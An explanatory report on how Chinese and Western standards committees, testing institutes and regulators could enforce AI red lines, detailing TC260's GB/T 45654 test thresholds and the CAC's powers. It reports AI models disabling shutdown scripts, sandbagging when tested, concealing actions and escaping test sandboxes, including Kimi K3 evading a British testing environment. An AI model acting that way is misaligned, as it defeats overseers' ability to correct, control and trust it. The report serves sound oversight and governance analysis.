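# State testing bodies and standards committees as enforcers of AI red lines in China and the West

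## Red lines and the steps that would enforce them

A red line is a capability or behaviour of an AI system that nobody should allow, whatever the benefit. Proposals for red lines mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. China, the United States, Britain and the European Union all have public bodies that write safety standards for such models, test them or supervise their developers. A model is released when its developer makes it available to others, either as a hosted service or as a file of weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) that anyone with the right hardware can run. Whether any of these bodies could stop the release of a model that crossed a red line depends on the country and the form of the release, and the body that detects a problem is often different from the body that can act on it.

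### What the scientists agreed in Beijing

Chinese and Western scientists drew up a list of red lines at the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS is a series of meetings between leading researchers that has since reached its fifth round. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and staff of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out five things: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about any of these.

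Replication and weapons have remained part of the debate since. A later campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, reported agreement across its workshops on six domains, including loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

The two lines require different kinds of evidence. The replication line bars any system with the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A tester can look for that ability in the finished model, in a closed laboratory. The weapons line bars systems that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". To measure that increase, a tester also needs a baseline, such as what the same people could have done with a search engine and a textbook. The signatories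 did not quantify "substantially".

The Beijing statement binds no government or company. AI Safety in China pointed out that the signatures of people from Zhipu and ByteDance did not commit those companies to any concrete measures. On the second day, the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials responded with enthusiasm, but that does not amount to policy.

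Governments have since discussed the subject more than they have regulated it together. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but it has no mechanism for verification or enforcement, as the security scholar Erica Lonergan noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed there that a human should be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent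 says*, 2026). That is a kind of red line, but it doesn't affect who may release a model. A few days later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Until such a framework exists, enforcement has to come from national authorities and the European Union.

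### Four steps from a sentence to a stopped release

Enforcing a red line takes four steps. Someone has to write a criterion precise enough that two testers would agree on whether a model meets it. Someone has to run the test. An authority has to use the result to decide whether the model may be released. And someone has to be able to penalize developers who ignore that decision.

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model next week. In the laboratory, engineers give the model a login to a rented server. In three out of ten attempts, the model copies its weights to the server and starts a second copy of itself there.

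Without a written criterion, nobody can say whether this model has crossed the line. The Beijing wording depends on human approval and assistance, and the developer's lawyer could argue that the login was assistance. A usable criterion would specify in advance which tools the model gets, how many successes count as crossing the line, and whether the testers switch off the safeguards first. Existing law offers little help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that where these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit particular uses, whereas the debate on red lines is largely about what a model can do, whoever uses it. Negotiators would find the least national practice to copy in the domains where the potential harm is worst.

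If the criterion exists but no outside body runs the test, the authorities know only what the developer chose to measure and disclose. Even an outside tester can reach the wrong result if the model performs worse in the test than it could. The Beijing red line on deception is therefore of practical use, because a model that misleads its testers about replication makes every later enforcement step fail too.

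Suppose next that an institute runs the test, gets its three successes in ten and sends the developer a report. If no authority is responsible for deciding whether the model may be released, the release goes ahead on schedule regardless of the report. The authority also needs a rule for doubtful cases. IDAIS put the onus on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. Under that rule an inconclusive test would block the release, whereas it would allow the release if the state had to prove danger.

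Finally, if the law sets no penalty and provides no way to take a model offline, a developer can release the model even after an authority has refused to approve it, judging that a lead over its competitors outweighs some bad publicity. The Beijing signatories offered fairly little on this point. They wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" but did not describe the levers. Their one specific penalty applies to countries, which would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their regulations below the common standard.

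Work on treaties divides the problem in a similar way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how one party could detect another's violations, but not how to respond to them. Better tests alone will therefore not produce a decision or a sanction.

### Four questions to put to any enforcer

Whether a given body can carry out any of these steps comes down to four questions.

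1. Can it compel access to the model? A body that depends on the developer's goodwill may get a late version, an incomplete one or nothing.
2. Does it act before release? Some authorities see a model only once the public does.
3. Can it forbid the release, or reverse it afterwards?
4. What is the penalty for disobedience? A fine that a large company can absorb works differently from the loss of a market.

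A body has the power to block if the law lets it forbid a model's release, or order a released model restricted or withdrawn, and punishes anyone who disobeys. An advisory body tests or recommends, and its findings bind no one unless another authority acts on them. It can still matter a good deal, because if a regulator with the power to block usually follows a laboratory's advice, a bad result from that laboratory will worry a developer almost as much as an order would. Assessing an advisory body therefore requires identifying that regulator and whether it has to heed the advice.

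### Standards, test reports, filings and licences

News reports about AI regulation often treat four kinds of document as though each were an approval. Only a licence always is one.

| Document | Who produces it | What it establishes | Does the release have to wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A committee, usually of experts, companies and officials | What a model or its developer should do, or how to test for it | No, unless a law or regulator requires compliance |
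| Test report | A laboratory or institute | How one version of a model performed on particular tests | No, unless a rule ties release to the result |
| Filing | The developer, which submits information for the regulator's records | That the authority knows about the model | Sometimes; it depends on whether the regulator can refuse the filing |
| Licence | The regulator | Permission to release | Yes |

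Filings cause the most confusion. A filing works as a licence if the regulator may reject it and the law bans unfiled services. If a developer only has to notify the authority, the filing just gives the state information.

Chinese legal scholars have argued over this choice in their proposals for a national AI law, which AI Safety in China compared in 2024. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a negative list of risky AI applications that would need a regulator's approval in advance, which amounts to a licence. A later draft, from a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, dropped the negative list. It would have required developers to register "critical AI systems", which include foundation models above an unspecified size, and to have them tested every year. Neither draft had legal force.

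The IDAIS scientists have asked for different things at different times. Their first statement, from October 2023, appears in the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It called for what amounted to a licence. Developers of the most advanced models would have to prove to a regulator, during training and before deployment, that the system would not cross a red line, and obtain approval. In Beijing five months later, the scientists asked for registration of large models and training runs. They kept the burden of proof on developers but did not mention a regulator's approval. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice later in 2024, specified that developers should provide this proof to domestic authorities.

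### Why open weights make timing decisive

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it after release, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. A regulator loses them too, because it can only order the developer to act on what the developer still controls. The 2023 IDAIS statement demanded the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies, but if the weights were open, nobody would know where the copies were.

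OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites it as an example of a release that could not be reversed, and reports over three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on the practical, unwritten knowledge that laboratory work in biology requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. These results do not mean that gpt-oss-120b crossed the weapons line, but no authority could have withdrawn it if someone had found a month later that it did.

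Safeguards that look adequate at release may also not last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests much more easily than a closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that thousands of such modified models already exist. A test of an open-weight model with its safeguards in place therefore shows rather little about what people will be running in six months.

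Some remedies partly work after a model's weights are released. Developers can embed a fingerprint in the weights that helps trace modified versions to their source, and they can monitor publicly hosted versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers both methods but still concludes that a downloaded model cannot be retracted. A government could presumably order a hosting site to remove the files, which would slow new downloads but would not stop people from running existing copies.

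An authority that acts a week late can still limit the damage from a hosted model. For open weights, the test and the decision are both too late unless they come before publication. A rule requiring this would have drawbacks, since open weights allow independent auditing, private use and reproducible research. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supports open-source development because it makes models easier to review, but he also wants all future models to pass a safety certification. The draft law from Zhang Linghan's group, by contrast, exempted free, open-source models entirely, which would have left the least reversible releases with the least supervision.

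### The bodies in question

In China, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts AI safety standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that registers public generative AI services. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does research and testing under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that includes CAICT, appears abroad as China's AI safety institute. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, Stanford University, 2025) found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office when it emerged in early 2025.

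The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal AI testing unit in the United States. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

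These three also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members compare testing methods. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK government announced the new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is only loosely Western, since its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya as well as the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Canada and Australia. China is not a member, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions of the network's first meeting in San Francisco in 2024.

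## TC260: what its AI safety standards require and when they bind

In China, TC260 would most likely be responsible for turning red lines into testable criteria. The committee has published more than 400 national standards on subjects from cryptography to cloud computing, and it had over 80 more in development in April 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project funded by the European Commission and European standards bodies to follow Chinese standard-setting. TC260's most detailed AI standard covers the text and images a model produces. The standard includes no test for whether a model can copy itself or help someone build a weapon, and it is formally voluntary.

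### Who writes the standards

TC260 drafts standards in working groups. In spring 2026 it set up Working Group 9 for AI security, under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs TC260's secretariat.

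Developers help write the standards that will apply to them. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, lists 41 drafting organisations. They include CESI, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a dozen or so universities and academy institutes, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The testing academy CAICT is not on the list. Zhang Linghan, whose group's draft AI law proposed yearly tests for critical AI systems, was an individual drafter.

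Engineers who build models know what a test can measure, so their involvement makes the standards more practical. It also gives companies a say in setting the pass mark, and they have little reason to want one that their current models would fail to reach.

TC260 takes political direction from the CAC. It prepared its latest governance framework under the CAC's guidance, and the CAC's data and technology support centre helped write it, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC also proposes standards itself. A TC260 text is therefore probably a fair guide to what the regulator wants, even where it has no legal force.

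### From draft to national standard

GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025, about two years after TC260 released a preliminary draft in October 2023. TC260 followed that draft with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024, and released a draft national standard for comment in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which formally issue national standards, released the final version on 25 April 2025.

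The May 2024 draft, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, included "safety assessment requirements" in its scope. The final version puts the assessment methods in an appendix marked "for reference". The minimum pass rate for generated content is still in the body of the standard, but the size of the question banks and the number of questions to sample are now formally suggestions.

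### Which documents have legal force

TC260 produces four main kinds of document on AI safety: mandatory national standards (numbered GB), recommended standards (GB/T), practice guides, and governance frameworks. China's Standardization Law forbids selling or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, but only encourages the use of recommended ones. Practice guides and governance frameworks rank below both kinds of standard.

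| Document | Example | Who issues it | Force on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | SAMR and SAC | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | SAMR and SAC | Voluntary |
| Practice guide or technical document | The February 2024 document on generative AI services | TC260 | None |
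| Governance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | None |

The mandatory labelling standard, SAMR and SAC's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), covers explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are embedded in the file's data. The two agencies issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect six months later. Labels have little to do with red lines, but the standard shows that China can make a technical AI requirement compulsory for a whole industry.

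Even a practice guide, the weakest kind of TC260 document, can gain force when a labeling scheme relies on it. In November 2025 the CAC published draft rules for security labels on internet-connected products, starting with household cameras. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide for the cameras, which is to serve as the basis for the tests. SESEC reported that by April a working group was discussing a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard. A company could ignore the guide, but its camera could not then earn the label.

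### How a recommended standard comes to bind

GB/T 45654 binds developers in the same indirect way. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI services, the Interim Measures, imposes duties in general terms, and the standard gives them technical content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared an early draft of the standard with the regulation and found that most of the draft's requirements had a counterpart there. The draft's rules on personal information, for instance, correspond to Article 9, and its rules on complaint channels to Article 15. A provider that falls short of the standard may therefore also breach the regulation.

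According to its introduction, GB/T 45654 is meant mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports "filing and registration management" as well as testing and evaluation. A provider needs the CAC's registration to offer such a service to the public. If the CAC judges applications by the standard, the provider has to meet it, even though the T in its number marks it as voluntary.

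This kind of obligation reaches only services that must register, and it is only as strict as the regulator's checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated SAMR and SAC's standard, thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, has since acknowledged gaps, telling state television in September 2026 that compliance testing still needed work. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carries the interview, in which Wang called for routine professional tests of contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The standard, which had then been in force for ten months, covers all of these in some form.

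### What GB/T 45654 requires

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are listed as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate content and unreliable content, which matter when someone uses the model for a sensitive service such as medical information or automatic control.

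Providers have to check the training data before they test the model. They may not collect from a source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, and they have to filter everything they collect. To test the model, they build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month. The first bank tests whether the generated content is acceptable, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer. The third bank is meant to detect models that refuse too much. It includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise have the model refuse.

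| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by keywords, classifiers or similar means | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Filtered training data | (none) | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by technical means, for each type of data | At least 96% and 98% acceptable |

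An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The content bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider chooses the topics of the remaining 870.

The 90% floor is stricter than it first appears because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's raw output. Providers must also screen what users type, using keyword lists or classifiers, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material. People who use a hosted service should therefore see fewer bad answers than the test result suggests, while anyone who downloads the model's weights gets the raw output.

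Test scores may also overstate a model's safety. The standard suggests that developers keep a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then retest the model. That passage does not require the later assessment to use different questions. A model that has learned the right answers to known questions may do worse on new ones.

### What a 90% pass rate lets through

A model that gives a dangerous answer to one question in 50 would produce about 20 dangerous answers in a sample of 1,000, a pass rate of 98%. The standard allows 100, and the count would seldom differ from 20 by more than about ten, so the model would almost certainly pass. If it then received a million similar questions a day, it would produce about 20,000 dangerous answers a day before any filtering.

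The overall rate also allows failures to cluster. Suppose the content bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about the promotion of terrorism, and the model fails those 50 and no others. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, so the model scores around 97.5%. The refusal test would probably not catch the problem either. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on terrorism, and a sample of 300 will include about 12 of these. If the model answers all 12 and refuses everything else, its refusal rate is 96%, one percentage point above the minimum.

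Even if the pass mark were raised to 100%, a perfect score on 1,000 questions would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, or one answer in 330. If the true rate of bad answers is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 acceptable answers in a row.

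Even then, the result would hold only for questions like those in the bank. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep rephrasing the request until something works, whereas the test draws questions at random.

These tolerances are reasonable for the standard's main purpose. Nobody can build a language model that never produces a discriminatory sentence, so a regulator that required one could not register any models. But a red line is supposed to hold regardless of the benefit of crossing it, so a tolerance of one in ten makes no sense for a red line.

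### Why a content test cannot express a limit on capability

The more basic difficulty is that the standard assesses text. Its 31 risks do not include self-replication, acquiring money or computing power, or deceiving testers. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably fall under danger to national security or content prohibited by law, and would therefore count as one unacceptable answer out of 1,000.

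The hypothetical model from the previous section, which copied itself to a rented server in three of ten attempts, could do very well under GB/T 45654. Assessors would ask it questions and check its answers for offensive text, but they would not give it the server access it needs to copy itself. A much weaker model might lose points for answers that repeat regional stereotypes.

A refusal is usually a good result in a content test, but in a capability test it doesn't show what the model can do, because a model that declines to plan a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. A 95% refusal rate therefore describes only the model with its safeguards in place. To measure capability, the tester first has to get past the refusals, for example by retraining the model to comply.

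Capability tests also require statistics. A single success under agreed conditions proves that a model can copy itself, however well it answers other questions. But if the model fails all ten attempts, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above roughly 26%. A criterion for replication therefore must also specify how many failed attempts are enough to clear a model.

TC260 could write such a criterion if it had the mandate. Its standard GB/T 45654 specifies a sample, a threshold and a rule for deciding whether the result complies, which is unusually concrete for an AI safety document. The committee has also discussed the more extreme risks, but in its governance frameworks, which are much less precise.

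### The governance frameworks, from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), was a means of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic programme on AI, and building consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It dealt mainly with flaws in AI systems and dangers that arise when people use them.

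The second version came out on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. It also put more emphasis on indirect effects, such as those on employment and ethics. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as evidence of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

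TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, goes considerably further. In the preface, the committee points to signs that AI systems are starting to improve themselves recursively, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control. One of its governing principles is that AI must always remain under human control. The committee wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to guarantee this.

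The passage closest to the Beijing red lines concerns models that behave in ways nobody intended. TC260 says that a model might, to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive its evaluators, hide its real capabilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

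The committee concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether safety evaluations are valid at all, a significant admission from a body that writes them. A model that recognises the style of a fixed question bank can behave well only while it is being tested, and GB/T 45654 has no safeguard against this except the monthly updates.

Framework 3.0 does not yet set a rule on catastrophic risk. TC260 intends to study norms for such risks that could gain broad agreement, and to act promptly against threats to human survival. The same section makes promoting innovation the first priority. The list of risks also includes export controls by unnamed countries, which TC260 classes as a danger to the AI supply chain, so Chinese and Western readers may understand "safety" to cover different risks.

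### Grading risks and managing agents

An appendix to Framework 3.0 gives principles for grading risks by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Countermeasures should match the grade. This is sensible for most purposes, because a customer service bot and a system that controls a power grid need different precautions even if the same model runs both.

This kind of grade matches a red line only if capability alone can put a system in the highest category. A model that twenty researchers use in one laboratory ranks low on scale of use, and perhaps on setting, even though the laboratory is where a tester would hope to discover that it can replicate itself.

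Another appendix is a risk management framework for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. In the main text, TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have too many permissions or use a stolen identity. It may misunderstand its instructions, or an attacker may substitute another goal. The tools it calls may be compromised, and so may its memory. Most of these are familiar security problems in a new setting. The section on cyberattacks adds a less familiar risk, that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system because doing so helps it finish the task.

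Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees the focus on agents as the main change from the earlier versions. According to Wen, the shift from models that answer questions to agents that act came in late 2025. GB/T 45654, with its banks of questions and answers, took effect at about that time.

### A measuring stick for regulators

Framework 3.0 is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. The Chinese version of the same television interview, reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes it as a measuring stick that supervisors can hold up against a company. Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to win more trust from their customers.

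This is one scholar's view of how regulators could behave, and Wen gave no example of the CAC penalising anyone for departing from a framework. It is still plausible, because the CAC guided the drafting. But a framework has to be specific for regulators to measure companies against it. Officials can easily check whether a company has an emergency plan, but they would find it much harder to judge from a general description whether a model has hidden its capabilities from a tester.

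The interviewer in the 华侨网 version said that Framework 3.0 had drawn red lines for open-source models and named prohibited acts. The remark concerned how people download and use such models, so these lines seem to restrict users, whereas the Beijing list restricts the systems themselves. Wen replied that safety measures should become stricter as the risk rises and looser as it falls, but his reply did not address whether anything should be prohibited altogether.

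### The agent standards in preparation

In 2026 the CAC proposed a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications, and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile is leading the drafting. According to SESEC, the standard would apply to agents that can use system or local tools to carry out operations, whether they run in the cloud or on phones, computers or wearable devices. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have to control which permissions and tools an agent can use, involve a human in high-risk operations, keep logs, block abnormal behaviour and provide an emergency shutdown.

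Several of these requirements are relevant to loss of control. If the hypothetical model tried to copy its weights from inside a compliant application, the permission system should stop it, or at least the log should record the attempt. The incidents in Framework 3.0 suggest how demanding the test would have to be, since an emergency shutdown is of little use if the model can rewrite the script that triggers it. The standard would still regulate only the controls around an agent, not the underlying model's abilities, so someone could avoid those controls by running the same model without the application.

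Its fate is uncertain. Participants at the committee's spring meeting disagreed about what counts as an agent, and some feared that binding rules for an immature technology would hold back innovation. Another mandatory standard, for AI services that imitate human companions, suggests how long the process may take. The CAC issued the underlying regulation in April 2026, and the leaders of Working Group 9 expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027.

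A separate working group on data security has proposed a standard for how agents handle data. It would require checks while the agent is running and, where necessary, confirmation by two people in high-impact settings such as critical infrastructure. Working Group 9 also discussed eight new projects for 2026 and five standards already under development. None of the proposals SESEC described limits replication, weapons knowledge or deception of evaluators.

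### What TC260 could do about a dangerous model

TC260 cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and it does not assess models, verify results or carry out spot checks itself. Under GB/T 45654, the provider prepares the question banks and keeps the records that an assessor works from. In an interview published by 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutions behind Framework 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

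Its criteria can apply before release, but only where a regulator demands compliance at that point, as regulators normally do for hosted services that need registration. Open weights are a harder case because GB/T 45654 defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI to the public through an interactive interface, a programming interface "etc.", and a developer who only uploads weights does not obviously fit that definition. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy, but the committee's most precise test is written for services and may never apply to open weights.

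TC260 also cannot forbid a release, order a model withdrawn or impose penalties. It is an advisory body, but its advice carries unusual weight because the CAC helps to shape it and then decides how to use it. A provider that violates a mandatory standard breaks the law, and other authorities handle the violation. If a provider ignores a recommended standard, the CAC decides what consequences follow, if any.

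## The Cyberspace Administration of China's power to keep a model off the market

The CAC can stop a company from offering an AI service to the Chinese public and can order it to suspend one that is already running. This power rests mainly on the Interim Measures, the 2023 regulation on generative AI services. The regulation mostly covers the content that AI systems show people. It exempts models that a developer uses only internally and has no provision on publishing weights, so the CAC has much more power over chatbots than over the models behind them.

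### What the Interim Measures allow

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), they are a binding administrative measure issued jointly by seven national authorities, including the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

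Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other institutions may develop and use generative AI without following the Measures if they do not offer it to the public there. Article 22 counts a programming interface (API) as a way of providing a service, so a developer is not exempt merely because another company runs the chat window.

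Under Article 17 of the Measures, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define this phrase. Article 17 sets no date for either step, but the authorities treat both as conditions for launch. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the duty to file covers every public-facing AI service in China, including those that foreign companies develop. The duty depends on whether a service can influence the public, so a model that is dangerous for some other reason does not trigger it.

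Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections. They must explain where their training data comes from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. The article doesn't list model weights or a version of the model without safeguards, which a tester would need to measure dangerous capabilities. An inspector could perhaps demand these as "necessary" support.

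Regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 allows regulators to issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for corrections. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Conduct that amounts to a crime leads to prosecution.

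The CAC has less power over a provider with no staff or assets in China, so Article 20 lets it notify other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules. This presumably means blocking access.

### What has changed since 2023

The Interim Measures still apply more than three years later, and no amended version appears to have replaced them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, cites them as the basis for the agency's latest approvals. A comprehensive AI law entered the State Council's legislative plan in 2023 but had not passed when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared in October. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August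 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law with effect from 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 directs the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation", in the translation that *Boiling the Frog* (2026) uses. On its own, the article does not oblige developers to test a model, and it gives the CAC no new procedure for keeping one off the market.

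The amendment also raised fines. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties now faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. The previous maximum was 100,000 yuan. Operators of critical infrastructure face fines of up to 10 million yuan in especially grave cases. A large AI company could afford either fine, so losing access to Chinese users is a much bigger threat.

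On 8 May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission issued the newest rules, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. Developers are to distinguish between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone. The user keeps the final say over what the agent does autonomously.

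The Opinions set up two levels of supervision. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to impose filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves, while platforms and industry associations monitor them. Including recalls extends supervision beyond checks before launch. But the Opinions set no penalties, and regulators have to rely on existing laws and standards to carry out a recall.

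The level of supervision depends on where people use an agent. A company that sold the self-copying model from the earlier example as an office assistant would fall under the lighter rules. The company would still have to make a filing if it offered the agent to the public as a generative AI service.

Geopolitechs attributes some of this to disagreement about loss of control. Many Chinese experts think the alarming scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in reality people can cap its computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. This argument is reasonable for most commercial agents but less reassuring for frontier models, because it depends on the limits holding. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British testing environment in August 2026.

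### From application to the public list

Chinese regulators distinguish between filing (*beian*) and registration (*dengji*). A service that uses the company's own model, or one it has fine-tuned, generally needs a filing with the CAC. An application that just calls an already filed model through an API needs only registration with a local CAC office. Registration is quicker and, according to Pi and colleagues, requires no substantive approval in advance.

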